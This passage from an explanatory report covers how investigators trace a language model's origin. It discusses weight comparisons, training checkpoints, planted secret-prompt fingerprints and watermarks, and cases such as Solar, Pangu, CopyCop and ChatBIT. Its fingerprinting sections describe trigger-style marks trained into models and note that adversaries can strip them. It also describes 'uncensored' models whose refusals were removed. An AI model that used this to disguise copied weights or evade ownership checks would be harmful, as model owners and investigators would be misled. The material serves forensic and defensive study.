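This makes ordinary fine-tuning of GLM a very unlikely explanation for Solar. It is weaker evidence against a deliberate disguise, since someone could change the LayerNorm parameters and adjust the neighbouring matrices to compensate. Yoon and colleagues had avoided these parameters in their analysis of Pangu because they are easy to manipulate. They also make up only about 0.0004% of Solar's weights, according to Kim, as reported by Asia Business Daily. That matches the parameter count, since each of Solar's 48 layers has two sets of 4,096, or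 393,216 in all.

Sionic AI concluded that LayerNorm parameters alone could not show whether Solar was derived from GLM, and called for tests of the other weights and the activations. This conclusion removed the basis for its accusation but did not prove that Upstage had trained Solar from scratch.

### Training logs and checkpoints as evidence

Within days, Upstage answered the accusation at a public session in Seoul, presenting training logs and *checkpoints* (copies of a model's weights saved during training). Such records can support a claim of independent training far more directly than an argument about the accuser's statistic.

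A log typically records the model's *loss*, which is the logarithm of its perplexity and falls as the model gets better at predicting text. An untrained model treats every token as about equally likely, so its loss starts near the logarithm of the vocabulary size, or about 11.5 for 100,000 tokens. A run that continued from a finished model with the same vocabulary would start much lower, perhaps at 2 or 3. If a copier replaced the vocabulary, the loss might also start high, but it should fall unusually quickly because most of the model would already be trained.

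Anyone can edit a log, so its value as evidence depends largely on the checkpoints. An investigator can run each checkpoint on the same text and check whether its loss matches the log, and can also compare the earliest checkpoint with the alleged base model. If the developer started from that base, the resemblance should be strongest in the earliest checkpoint, before further training changed the weights. This comparison could be particularly useful for a model like Pangu, because training on trillions of tokens could have weakened any resemblance in the released version.

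Convincing false checkpoints would be difficult to produce. A developer could mix random weights with the finished ones in gradually changing proportions, but these models would probably perform badly, and their losses would not follow a normal training curve. The investigator could also ask the developer to repeat a short stretch of training from one checkpoint and see whether it leads to the next.

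The records have to cover the whole run to be useful. If the earliest checkpoint comes from halfway through training, the developer could have copied another model before that point. The last checkpoint must also match the released model, or lead to it through documented further training. Otherwise, the records might be from a different model.

### Comparing the disputes

| | Pangu Pro MoE | Solar Open 100B |
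|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Spread of the weights in each layer's attention matrices | Cosine similarity of LayerNorm parameters |
| Comparison with unrelated models | Included from the start, but with few developers | Comparison with Phi in the correction showed the similarity was normal |
| Response from the accused | A denial, apparently without training records | A public session with logs and checkpoints |
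| Who judged | No agreed judge | The public, with the accuser revising its own analysis |
| Outcome | Unresolved | Accusation no longer supported by its original evidence |

HonestAGI chose the better statistic, which can separate most related models from unrelated ones on a standard benchmark. Raw cosine similarity of LayerNorm parameters can barely separate them. But the strength of both accusations depended on which unrelated models the accusers used for comparison. Adding Phi was enough to undermine the case against Solar, and adding Mistral and DeepSeek models might also undermine the case against Pangu, depending on how Chen and colleagues scaled their results.

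A model's origin is much easier to trace when the model has a very unusual trait, as an earlier dispute shows. Zhang and Goldstein describe a 2024 case in which users accused the makers of Llama3-V of copying MiniCPM, a Chinese model that works with images as well as text. The users tested Llama3-V with rare ancient Chinese inscriptions and their modern equivalents. Few unrelated models could read these, so the ability to do so is better evidence of copying than a broad trend in the weights, which unrelated models often share.

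The accusers' conduct also affected how the disputes ended. Ko's company made its claim under its own name, responded to criticism and published the analysis that undermined the claim. HonestAGI's authors are hard to identify and removed their original post, so Huawei had nobody to debate in public. Others can still check their measurements by repeating them on the public weights, but their anonymity makes their claims about the intentions of Huawei's staff very hard to assess.

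No neutral technical body ruled on either case. Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled* reports that South Korea's science minister thanked both chief executives and that a senior presidential official praised the "clean resolution". These were political endorsements of how the companies handled the dispute, not findings about the weights. Venture Square's *Upstage's AI plagiarism controversy ends…K-AI ecosystem verification draws attention* reports calls in the industry for a scientific and transparent system to check such claims in future.

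The Solar dispute is resolved in the sense that the accuser no longer relies on the original evidence and Upstage has given a credible account of its training, but the Pangu dispute is still open. The reported correlation is high enough to justify further investigation but too uncertain to show that Pangu was derived from another model, and Huawei's denial doesn't explain the similarity. Huawei could help settle the dispute by letting independent researchers examine the model's earliest checkpoints, if it kept them.

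## Identifying marks planted before release

The organisers of the 2022 competition assumed that the owner had planted nothing in the model, and the tests on Pangu and Solar also looked only for traces of ordinary training. An owner who fears losing a copy can add a trait to look for later. Because the owner chooses the trait, it can be one that hardly any unrelated model would show. The owner has to act early, though, since a mark planted in May can't identify a copy that someone took in April. (Researchers often call planted marks "fingerprints" too.)

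### Secret prompts with fixed answers

The simplest mark is a secret prompt with an answer that other models would be very unlikely to give. *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes an early version. The owner writes ten prompts, each a jumble of classical Chinese, Japanese Pokémon names and random tokens followed by the word "FINGERPRINT". The required answer to all ten is the Japanese word for hedgehog. The owner mixes them with fifty ordinary instructions, which help to preserve the model's normal behaviour, and fine-tunes the model on all sixty before releasing it. The fine-tuning took less than a minute on one chip for a model with 13 billion weights. To test a suspect model, the owner sends it the ten prompts and counts how many produce the required answer.

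The researchers marked 11 models and fine-tuned them on ordinary datasets of 15,000 to 73,000 examples, which produced 51 descendants. Most of the marks planted by adjusting all the weights disappeared. For ten of the 11 models, the descendants gave the required answer to only 32% to 44% of the secret prompts on average.

Another version survived in all 51 descendants, but it requires part of the suspect's weights. The owner inserts the suspect's token table and a private adapter into the original model, then sends the secret prompts to the combined model. An investigator with that much access can often recognise a descendant by comparing the weights directly, without any planted mark, which makes the perfect score less useful.

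A later refinement by Xu and colleagues matters more for black-box access. They rewrote the secret prompts as conversations and trained the model only on the answers, not on the jumbled text before them. Of 12 descendants of four models, 11 gave every required answer and one gave 75% of them. With moderately random sampling, the averages ranged from 87.5% to 100%.

*PREE* (2025), which proposes a rival method, reports much worse survival for Xu and colleagues' marks. Almost none survived LoRA fine-tuning on large datasets, while more than half of PREE's own did. The PREE tests continued fine-tuning until the model stopped improving, whereas Xu and colleagues stopped after three passes through the data, which may explain part of the difference. *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) reports that nearly all its marked models with 3 or 7 billion weights kept their marks after three passes, but it tested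 only ten marked versions of each model. Survival appears to depend a good deal on how the owner plants the mark and how long the other party trains.

These tests all used ordinary fine-tuning. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025) shows that informed adversaries have defeated some schemes, so a missing mark doesn't prove that a suspect model is unrelated.

### How much five matches prove

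Suppose an unrelated model has a probability of 0.01 of giving the required answer to one secret prompt. If its answers to five prompts are independent, the probability that all five match is

0.01⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰

or one in ten billion. The calculation goes badly wrong if the matches have a common cause. Suppose one unrelated model in 1,000 gives all five answers because its training data included a web page that listed the prompts and answers. The probability of a match on any one prompt would still be close to 0.01, but the probability of five matches would be at least 0.001, which is ten million times higher than the calculation gives.

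Xu and colleagues' prompts are not independent, since they all end with the same word and require the same answer. Ten replies of "hedgehog" would still be strong evidence, because few models respond to gibberish that way, but multiplying the ten probabilities would overstate its strength.

The owner must also have fixed the prompts and answers before testing the suspect model. An owner who tries 500 prompts on an unrelated model, each with a 1% chance of a match, should expect about five matches and would get at least five about 56% of the time. It would be very misleading to show a court only those five prompts and quote odds of one in ten billion, which is the chance that five prompts fixed in advance would all match.

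Fine-tuning usually erases some marks, so the owner needs to decide in advance how many must match. *Hey, That's My Model!* (Russinovich and Salem, 2024) requires matches on two out of ten questions. It puts the false-positive rate at about 4.5 in 100,000, which corresponds to a 0.1% chance that an unrelated model matches on any one question. If that chance were 1%, the same rule would wrongly match about 0.43% of unrelated models, or 95 times as many. An owner should therefore measure the chance on a range of unrelated models instead of assuming it.

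### Why an owner might want thousands

An owner who plants only ten marks may soon run out, because proving a match in public reveals the mark's prompt, and in the worst case each mark works only once. Planting more marks also leaves more of them after fine-tuning and lets the owner put different ones in different copies.

Earlier marks paired natural English prompts with random words as answers, and planting more than about 256 of them considerably reduced the model's performance. Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, planted 24,576 marks in Llama 3.1 8B without a significant drop in performance by choosing answers that are unusual but still make sense. One of their prompts is "Proteins are the building blocks of life, and they play a vital role". The marked model continues with "as enzymes in the body" instead of the obvious next word,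 "in".

To choose an answer, the owner ranks the possible next tokens by their probability under the unmarked model. The owner skips the most likely tokens, which together account for 80% of the probability, and picks one of the next three at random. The chosen tokens had an average probability of 1.4% under the unmarked model. The owner then fine-tunes the model to produce the chosen tokens, mixing in ordinary text and pulling the weights partway back towards their original values after each step.

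After fine-tuning on the Alpaca dataset, 77% of 1,024 marks survived. With 8,192 marks, just over 60% survived, or about 5,000. When the researchers used random answers with the same safeguards, only 9% survived. The safeguards protect the model's general ability but make the marks less likely to survive. Without them, 97% of the 1,024 marks survived.

Fine-tuning on more Alpaca examples erased more marks, but a mathematics dataset four times as large erased fewer, probably because its questions were less like the secret prompts. Foley and colleagues found that unfamiliar training data made a model's natural traits harder to recognise. Planted marks, by contrast, may survive fine-tuning for a narrow task quite well if they concern other subjects.

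Many services put their own instructions before each user's message. In an experiment with 1,024 marks, adding such instructions reduced the share that worked from 99% to 55%. The share stayed above 98% when the researchers included various instructions while planting the marks.

The random choice of answers also solves the problem of independence. An unrelated model may resemble the owner's closely, but it can't anticipate which of the three tokens the owner secretly picked, so its chance of a match is at most one in three for each prompt. The choices are independent, and so are the matches. For M prompts with k possible answers each, the probability of at least m matches is at most

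exp(−(2/M) × (m − M/k)²)

provided that m is larger than M/k. If an owner tests 100 marks with three possible answers each and 77 match, the limit is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁷. As with Kuditipudi and colleagues' training-order test, this holds even if the two developers used the same data, because the guarantee comes from the owner's own random choices.

### A different set for each customer

A developer that supplies its model to several companies can plant different marks in each copy. If the weights later appear on a public site, the marks show which company's copy leaked, however many people have downloaded it since. They don't identify an employee who passed the copy on, as in the Miqu leak, or an intruder who stole it.

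Customers might try to avoid detection by pooling their copies and comparing the answers. If no two copies shared a mark, they would answer any test prompt differently, and the customers could tell which prompts were tests. Nasery and colleagues therefore assign each mark to a random selection of copies, so that any small group of copies has some marks in common.

One experiment used 2,048 marks and 2,048 copies of the model. Each mark had a 24.3% chance of going into any particular copy, so each copy contained about 498 marks. The owner tests a suspect model for every mark and gives each customer one point for each mark found that was also in that customer's copy. If one customer leaked their copy and all its marks survived, that customer would score about 498 and any other customer about 121.

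If three customers pool their copies, they have about 29 marks in common (2,048 × 0.243³). All three copies answer those prompts the same way, so comparing them doesn't reveal that the prompts are tests. On these marks alone, each of the three scores about 29, while an innocent customer scores about 7. The group can distort the scores somewhat through its answers to other prompts, but in the experiments the owner almost always identified a member when there were more than about 2,000 marks in total.

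The scheme guarantees finding only one member of the group. The number of marks needed also rises steeply with the size of the group. By the researchers' formula, five customers require about 770 times as many marks as three. The researchers don't expect large groups, because running five models for every request costs five times as much. They haven't tested what happens when customers both pool their copies and fine-tune them.

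Someone will always have the highest score, even if the suspect model contains no marks, so the owner must first show that the suspect model matches far more marks than an unrelated model would.

### Marks in the generated text

An investigator who has only a collection of posts can't test the model with secret prompts, so recognising its text requires a mark that appears in whatever it writes. *Mark Your LLM* (2025) distinguishes marks for detecting text, which should be visible for as many inputs as possible, from marks for proving ownership, which needn't be.

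A common method uses a secret key and the previous token to divide the vocabulary into green and red tokens, then makes the green ones more likely. If a quarter of the vocabulary is green, 200 tokens of unmarked text should contain about 50 green ones, with a standard deviation of about 6. Only about one unmarked passage in 450,000 would have 80 or more, which is nearly five standard deviations above the average.

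Companies that sell access to a model can add this kind of mark in the software that picks each token. But anyone with the weights can run them with different software, so a mark meant to identify copies has to be in the weights. *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025) tests several ways of putting it there. Some train the model to imitate output that already contains a mark, such as the green-token mark or one based on a secret random sequence. In another, GaussMark, the owner adds small random numbers to one weight matrix and later checks whether a text fits them.

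The researchers marked Llama 2 7B, fine-tuned it for 2,500 steps and generated 100 passages of 200 tokens from it for each test. The table shows the share of passages in which they detected the mark, with the false positive rate set at 5%.

| Mark | Before fine-tuning | After LoRA on mathematics | After full fine-tuning on mathematics | After full fine-tuning on web text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green tokens | 99% | 99% | 55% | 22% |
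| Secret random sequence | 81% | 47% | 12% | 10% |
| GaussMark | 99% | 96% | 66% | 29% |

Fine-tuning with LoRA on web text damaged the green-token mark less than full fine-tuning did, but still reduced its detection rate to 52%. Gloaguen and colleagues concluded that no existing method was durable enough.

The results for models fine-tuned on mathematics look encouraging for narrow fine-tuning, especially with LoRA, but the test passages were continuations of news articles. The marks were significantly weaker in tests on mathematics. A thief's service will mostly produce text on the subject it was fine-tuned for, where the mark fades fastest. Investigators could ask about other subjects if they can send the service prompts, but not if they have only published text.

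Developers of newer schemes report that their marks survive fine-tuning better. *MarkTune* (2025) describes a mark that remained detectable to a substantial degree after 1,500 steps of LoRA on web text, unlike GaussMark and the green-token mark. *OpenStamp* (2026), which changes the layer that turns a model's activations into token scores, also claims better resistance to fine-tuning than earlier methods, but leaves detection with statistical guarantees to future work. *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (2026) found no earlier work that had directly improved a mark's survival when the marked model is merged with others. These schemes have made progress since early 2025, but the evidence comes from their own developers and doesn't yet show that a text mark would reliably survive fine-tuning by an unknown thief.

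In *The Shape of Ownership*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) train a model to end its answers on one subject, such as medical diagnosis, with sentences whose meaning follows one of several secret patterns. A pattern might be a particular way of relating the clinical evidence to the diagnosis, and the wording and grammar can vary. To test a suspect model, the owner asks it 100 ordinary questions on that subject and counts the answers that follow one of the patterns. From tests on unmarked models, the researchers estimated that at most 2.95% of an unrelated model's answers would match by chance. They count the mark as present only if more than 22 answers match, which keeps the calculated false-positive rate below 1 in 1,000. They detected the mark in all 57 combinations of model and test condition, some of which included further fine-tuning.

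The mark also passed to models trained only on the marked model's answers, even when just 5% of those answers were on the chosen subject. This helps an owner detect distillation, but finding the mark doesn't establish that a model was built from the original's weights. Secret prompts are less likely to cause this confusion, because a distilled model would normally learn the required answers only if someone had sent those prompts to the original.

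### False claims and registration

A dishonest claimant can question an unrelated model, note its more unusual answers and later present these as marks they planted years ago, all of which will match. Xu and colleagues also warn that a claimant could choose a prompt so general that many models would give the required answer. With the version of their method that uses a private adapter, a claimant could also train a new adapter to get the right answer from somebody else's model.

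Registration makes false claims of ownership much harder. Before releasing the model, the owner deposits the prompts, the answers, any private adapter and the number of matches required with a trusted body that records the date. The owner can keep the marks secret by depositing only a cryptographic hash of them. The registration must predate the suspect model, not just the accusation, because otherwise the claimant could have queried the suspect model and registered its answers as marks.

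The trusted body should also disclose how many sets of marks each owner has registered, because a claimant could register 10,000 sets and reveal only the best match. If each set had a one-in-a-million chance of matching an unrelated model, the chance that at least one would match would be about 1%.

Russinovich and Salem, and Nasery and colleagues, add a safeguard by using a secret key and a hash function to determine the required answers, so the claimant can't choose them to suit the suspect model. Nasery and colleagues argue that this makes false claims computationally infeasible. That is plausible with hundreds of marks but not with five. If each prompt has three possible answers and the suspect model always gives one of them, about one key in 243 will match all five by chance. A claimant could try keys until one matched, but registering the key in advance prevents this.

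*FIT-Print* (2025) proposes a method that depends on a registry, but no suitable one existed at the time. It suggests that an intellectual property office or an AI regulator could run one. *iSeal* (2025) also uses a third party, a judge who assigns the test prompts and required answers.

Several parties can plant marks in the same model. Xu and colleagues planted three sets of marks one after another in Llama 2 7B, and all three still worked after further fine-tuning. A thief could therefore add marks to a stolen model and claim to have made it. Russinovich and Salem propose settling such disputes by examining the earliest published version, which should contain the owner's marks but not the thief's. An owner who never published the model would need another dated record, such as a registered hash of the weights.

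Someone who fine-tunes a public model with permission can use marks to prove the narrower claim that a copy came from their version. If the unfinished models exposed in the Fireworks AI breaches were built on public ones, marks planted early in the customers' fine-tuning could have distinguished their models from other versions of the same public models.

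## Adapted models in use: an influence campaign and a military chatbot

The organisers of the 2022 competition feared that propagandists would fine-tune someone else's language model to write misinformation in bulk. Two similar uses have been reported since. CopyCop, a Russian influence network, probably uses a version of Meta's Llama 3 to write articles for hundreds of fake news sites. Researchers with links to the Chinese military built a chatbot, ChatBIT, on an earlier Meta model. According to the published accounts, both started from models in public circulation, not stolen secret weights. Both base models were named publicly, apparently without anyone comparing weights or running a statistical test on the outputs.

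### The claims about CopyCop

The main source on CopyCop's model is *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025), by the security company Recorded Future. The company's research division, Insikt Group, has followed the network since early 2024. By its count, CopyCop set up more than 300 websites in the first nine months of 2025, most of them posing as news outlets. The sites publish fake scoops about Western politicians among large amounts of real news rewritten by a language model. Insikt Group thinks they are run by John Mark Dougan, a former deputy sheriff from Florida who fled to Moscow.

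They make five separate claims, with different degrees of confidence.

| Claim | Main evidence | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| A language model rewrites the articles | Leftover messages in the text | "Almost certainly" |
| The operators run an uncensored model on their own servers | Dougan's statements, a login page, a script | "Very likely" |
| The model is a version of Llama 3 | Dougan's remarks, a stated cut-off date, earlier press reporting | "Likely" |
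| It is one of two named versions | Their popularity | "Likely" in the key findings, "potentially" in the body |
| Dougan runs the websites with Russian state support | Hosting, registrations, documents | "Very likely" |

An "uncensored" model has been altered so that it no longer refuses requests. The two named versions are dolphin-2.9-llama3-8b and Llama-3-8B-Lexi-Uncensored. Both are free downloads made by other people, so CopyCop's operators may not have fine-tuned anything themselves.

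These claims easily lose their hedges when others repeat them. For example, an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI-Powered Russian Disinformation Network Expands with Hundreds of Fake News Sites* (2025) states as fact that the network uses Llama 3.

### Leftover messages in the articles

Chat models often add remarks addressed to whoever sent the prompt, and CopyCop published some of these by mistake. One "exclusive" about a planned Russian attack on Ukraine, supposedly based on leaked NATO intelligence, ended with a note that the rewrite aimed to be clear and concise. The note is strong evidence that a machine wrote the article, but it doesn't identify the model, because almost any chat model could have added it.

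A message in an article of 19 February 2025 is more informative because it includes a "knowledge cutoff" of January 2023. Recorded Future compared this with Meta's stated cutoff of March 2023 for one of its Llama models. The dates are close but don't match, and the analysts accept that a model's output can be inexact about its own cutoff. A Llama model could therefore produce the January 2023 date, but so could a model with a different cutoff, especially if its fine-tuning data included another model's answers with that date. The message also comes from a single article, and a network with 300 websites could use several models.

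The analysts don't report measuring how strong this clue is, though it wouldn't be hard. The leftover messages reveal most of the prompt, which asked the model to rewrite a text, keep all the details and return the result as JSON (a format that other software can read). An investigator could send that request to various candidate models thousands of times, with unusable text attached, and count how often each one mentions January 2023. In a made-up example, if versions of Llama 3 did so in 4% of their answers and other models in 1%, the message would quadruple the odds that the model was Llama 3 rather than one of the others. The statistical tests on published text might do better with this many articles, but they require knowing the order of Llama 3's training data, which Meta hasn't published.

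The evidence for the two named versions is weaker still. Recorded Future chose them because they were the most popular uncensored versions on Hugging Face and in the model library of Ollama, a program for running models locally. Popularity is a sensible reason to test them first, but it isn't evidence that either one wrote these articles. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Hugging Face now lists more than 8,000 models under the search term "abliterated", which refers to one method of removing refusals. Many of them must be newer than CopyCop's articles, but there were surely more than two candidates in early 2025.

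The analysts also describe the two versions as based on Llama 3.1, although their names refer to Llama 3. The March 2023 cut-off also matches the 8-billion-weight Llama 3, whereas Meta gives December 2023 for Llama 3.1. This looks like a slip, but it matters for identifying the exact version.

Other leftover messages show the model failing to produce the JSON it was asked for. Recorded Future suggests that removing a model's refusals can make it worse at following instructions, which would explain these errors. That is plausible, but small models that still refuse requests make such errors too, so they don't show that CopyCop's model is uncensored.

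### Servers, a script and Dougan's own words

The evidence that CopyCop runs its own model comes mostly from outside the articles. In March 2025, a login page for Open WebUI, a program for chatting with language models, appeared on a domain called darkpulsar. The analysts had traced this domain to a server in Russia that almost certainly hosts several of Dougan's personal projects and known CopyCop websites. In an interview with French media, Dougan also showed a script with a function named "restart_ollama". Despite its name, Ollama runs models from many developers, as does Open WebUI. The login page and the script are therefore good evidence that Dougan runs models on his own machines, but they don't show which models he runs or that those models wrote the articles.

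The evidence that the campaign used Llama comes mainly from Dougan. At a round table in Moscow in January 2025, he said he had asked the state news agency TASS for articles to fine-tune models "originally trained in the West", and mentioned an uncensored version of Llama. Dougan isn't a reliable witness. He has denied running the websites, and the analysts think he set up some of them to mock the researchers and journalists who cover him. But he had no obvious reason to name the wrong American model to a Russian audience, and his remark fits the evidence from the servers. Without his remark, the case for Llama would depend largely on a cut-off date that is off by two months.

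His remark shows only that he wanted to fine-tune a model on Russian news. At the same event he complained that there were no very good models for promoting Russian news, which suggests that he didn't yet have one. The analysts don't say whether TASS supplied the articles.

Recorded Future also credits The Washington Post with an earlier finding that the network used Llama 3. But the newspaper's October 2024 investigation, as republished by the Sun Journal in Maine, names no base model and mentions only an "AI generator", so the basis for that finding is unclear.

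### Who runs the network

The evidence about who runs CopyCop is much stronger and hardly depends on which model the network used. In 2024, Recorded Future's *Russia-Linked CopyCop Uses LLMs to Weaponize Influence Content at Scale* said only that the network was "suspected to be operated from Russia". By September 2025 the company thought it very likely that Dougan ran the sites, with support from the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, a Moscow think tank, and from the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency.

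In between, The Washington Post published evidence from more than 150 documents that a European intelligence service had obtained. They recorded payments from a GRU officer to Dougan's bank account in Moscow, starting in April 2022. Some of the payments came after his sites began to have trouble using Western AI systems in spring 2024, and a new server followed that summer. Dougan denied any connection with the GRU and said the documents must be fabricated.

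On 31 December 2024, the US government imposed sanctions on the think tank and its director. According to the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Entities in Iran and Russia That Attempted to Interfere*, the GRU helped pay for at least 100 websites, a server that hosted generative AI tools, and the rent of the apartment where the server was kept. The announcement does not name Dougan or any model.

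In November 2026, hackers published files from Dougan's devices. Hock (2026) reports in *Hack Exposes Inner Workings of Russian Influence Operation „Storm-1516“* that the files confirm the think tank's funding. Dougan acknowledged the hack to NewsGuard, a company that tracks disinformation, according to *John Mark Dougan* in Vatnik Soup, a newsletter about pro-Russian propagandists. The files reached the public by a different route from the 2024 documents, which makes his claim of fabrication much harder to believe. They also reportedly include chats with AI systems. If the chats show which model Dougan was using, they could be far better evidence about the model than anything in the articles.

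If CopyCop's model turned out to be from Alibaba and not Meta, the evidence against Dougan would be just as strong.

### ChatBIT and its named base

ChatBIT's developers named its base model in a Chinese defence journal, so outsiders didn't have to work it out. In *Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) describe fine-tuning LLaMA-13B, a Meta model with 13 billion weights, on about 100,000 records of military dialogue that they had collected online. They wanted it to answer questions and hold conversations on military subjects, to help analysts interpret publicly available information. Two of the six researchers worked at institutes of the Academy of Military Science, the Chinese army's leading research body.

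ChatBIT scored between 1.6 and 3.2 points higher than Vicuna-13B, a general chat model also built on LLaMA, on four measures. All four count the words and phrases that an answer shares with a reference answer. A model can gain a few points on such measures by learning the style of the reference answers, so the result doesn't show that ChatBIT knows much more about military matters.

The chatbot became widely known through a Reuters article, *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024), which reported that the developers hoped to extend it to strategic planning, simulation training and command decisions. The developers didn't specify in their paper whether anyone had put ChatBIT into service, and Reuters couldn't confirm what it could do. It is therefore unclear whether ChatBIT has ever had an operator, although its developers are known.

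Meta didn't dispute the derivation. Molly Montgomery, its director of public policy, told Pomfret and Pang that any use of its models by the Chinese army was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy". The policy prohibits military uses, but Meta has few ways to enforce it against people who already have the weights. Meta also called the alleged role of a single outdated model "irrelevant", given how much China was investing in AI, in a statement quoted by Fortune (2024).

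Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, called 100,000 records "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of tokens used to train most models, and questioned what the developers had achieved. Such a small dataset is a good reason to doubt that ChatBIT gained much new knowledge, but the fine-tuning could still have worked, since the Stanford team turned LLaMA into Alpaca with about half as many examples.

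### Which LLaMA?

Although the base model is named, there is some doubt about which generation the developers used. Pomfret and Pang call it Llama 2 13B but say Meta released it in February 2023, when the first LLaMA came out; Llama 2 followed in July. Cheung (2024), in *PRC Adapts Meta’s Llama for Military and Security AI Applications*, also links it to Llama 2, but cites the paper on the first LLaMA and gives that model's one trillion tokens of training data. The abstract of the ChatBIT paper uses only the name "LLaMA-13B", which usually meant the first generation.

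The first generation therefore seems more likely. Unlike Llama 2, the first LLaMA was officially open only to approved applicants. If ChatBIT came from it, the developers may have applied for the weights, received them from a colleague or used a leaked copy, and it isn't clear from the abstract which they did. Anyone with ChatBIT's weights could determine which generation it came from by comparing them with the weights of both.

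### How far to trust a disclosure

A developer's statement is usually good evidence of a model's base, but it depends on the developer's honesty and care. The ChatBIT researchers had little to gain by falsely claiming that a Chinese military tool was built on an American model. They also compared their model with another LLaMA descendant of the same size, which is the natural comparison if the claim is true.

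Several publications repeat the claim, but they don't confirm it independently. Reuters and Cheung both relied on the paper. Haver (2025) cites the paper and both of those accounts in *Artificial Eyes*, a later Insikt Group study of AI in Chinese military intelligence. Haver worked from articles, patents and procurement records, and did not assess whether their technical claims were true.

Haver judges it likely that the Chinese army uses DeepSeek's models for intelligence work, because a defence contractor claimed to have supplied it with one. The contractor's claim deserves more suspicion than some other disclosures, because DeepSeek was already famous and the contractor had a commercial reason to use its name. Haver warns that companies selling such tools have an incentive to exaggerate.

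### What the model evidence added

In the CopyCop case, the model's outputs showed that a machine had written the articles but were only weak evidence of which model it was. The servers and the script showed that Dougan probably ran his own models, and he named Llama in his remarks. Documents and payments connected the operation to the Russian state. Governments could sanction the think tank and later Dougan based on the documents and payments, but Meta had no way to switch off a copy of Llama 3 on a server in Russia.

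Outputs and infrastructure played no part in identifying ChatBIT's base model. The paper includes a few sample answers, which Cheung describes, but the developers chose them to show ChatBIT doing better than Vicuna, and nobody appears to have used them to check its origin. Without the paper, outsiders might never have heard of ChatBIT. Even if they could have sent it prompts, tracing it might have been difficult. Its fine-tuning data was probably mostly in Chinese, which made up little of the first LLaMA's training data, and in Foley and colleagues' experiments a model fine-tuned on an unfamiliar language was the hardest to recognise.

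The choice of base model mattered more politically for ChatBIT than for CopyCop. Fortune reports that a congressional committee on China took note of the story and that Michael McCaul, who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, accused the Chinese Communist Party of exploiting Meta's model for military use. An equally capable chatbot built on a Chinese model would probably have attracted little attention in Washington.

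## What a match must prove to a platform, a court or a government

An owner whose test links a suspect model to its own can take the result to the website that hosts the suspect, a court or a government. Each makes a different decision and does different harm if the match is wrong. All of them need to know how likely it is that the suspect descends from the owner's model, which no test can determine from the two models alone.

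### From a test result to a probability

The missing number is the *prior* π, the probability of derivation before the test, judged from everything else the investigator knows. If a test detects a share d of true descendants and has a false-positive rate f, Bayes' rule gives the probability of derivation after a match:

P = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

Suppose the prior is 10%, the detection rate d is 90% and the false-positive rate f is 0.1%. Among 10,000 suspects like this one, 1,000 would be descendants, and the test would detect 900 of them. It would also flag 9 of the 9,000 unrelated models, so 900 of the 909 matches, or 99%, would be right. If f were 5%, the test would flag 450 unrelated models, and only 67% of matches would be right.

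| Prior | After a match, if f = 5% | After a match, if f = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 67% | 99% |
| 1% | 15% | 90% |
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 8% |

The two sides in a dispute will rarely agree on the prior probability that the suspect model came from the original. Starting from 50% instead of 10% raises the probability after a match from 67% to 95% with the weaker test, but barely changes it with the better one.

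A false-positive rate of 0.1% is hard to establish by experiment. Even if a test made no mistakes, its developers would need to try it on about 3,000 independent models unrelated to the owner's to show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Existing fingerprinting benchmarks are much smaller. Tests built on the owner's random choices, such as a shuffled training order or secretly chosen answers, avoid this problem because their false-positive rate can be calculated.

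A calculated p-value accounts only for matches that arise by chance, not for mistakes in running the test. Suppose one investigation in 1,000 produces a false match because somebody tested the wrong file or sent the prompts to the wrong server. The overall false-positive rate is then about 0.1%, even if the p-value is 10⁻²³. An owner with a p-value that small gains more from having a second laboratory repeat the test than from sending more prompts.

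### Suspects named in advance and suspects found by searching

An owner who screens a million unrelated models at a false-positive rate of 0.1% will get about 1,000 false matches. If the collection also holds 100 true descendants, the test will find about 90 of them, so only 8% of the matches will be correct (last row of the table).

Suppose the owner's server logs show that an intruder copied the weights to a particular data centre, and a new service soon appears there. The owner might put the prior at 50% and test only that service. A match at the same false-positive rate would make derivation 99.9% likely. A match multiplies the odds of derivation by d/f, or 900, in both cases, but the odds start higher here because the logs pointed to one suspect before the test.

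A search can still be useful as a first step. If the owner gives all 1,090 matches a second test with the same error rates, and the two tests' errors are independent, about 81 true descendants and one unrelated model will pass both. But if half of the false matches occurred because the models were trained on similar data, and the second test makes the same mistake, about 500 unrelated models will pass and only 14% of the remaining matches will be correct. The second test should therefore use a different kind of evidence from the first.

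Owners can also count the same evidence twice without noticing. An owner who suspects a service because its answers sound familiar, and then tests how similar the answers are, shouldn't also use the familiarity to raise the prior probability.

### Other explanations for a match

A false-positive rate averaged over all unrelated models may be wrong for the suspect model. In an invented example, a test flags 20% of the unrelated models that learned from the owner's training data but only 0.1% of the rest. If the suspect's developer used that data, the relevant rate is 20%, and if the prior probability that the suspect derives from the owner's model is 10%, a match is right only about a third of the time. The owner can use control models trained on the same data, or test for the order of the data instead of its content.

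Two models can match falsely because they were trained on the same data. A match between two models built on Llama 2 is correct but misleading, because the models are related even if neither developer took anything from the other. The owner then has to test whether the suspect model contains the changes the owner made to Llama 2.

No statistical test can show that a copy is unlicensed, because licensed and stolen copies have the same weights. Before accusing anyone, the owner should check its contracts, including those that let partners pass the model on. An accused operator that has a licence can settle the question by producing it.

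The remaining explanation is distillation, which can produce a match in some black-box tests even if nobody copied any weights. Some owners object to distillation as strongly as to theft, but they have to prove it in another way.

### The September 2026 advisory

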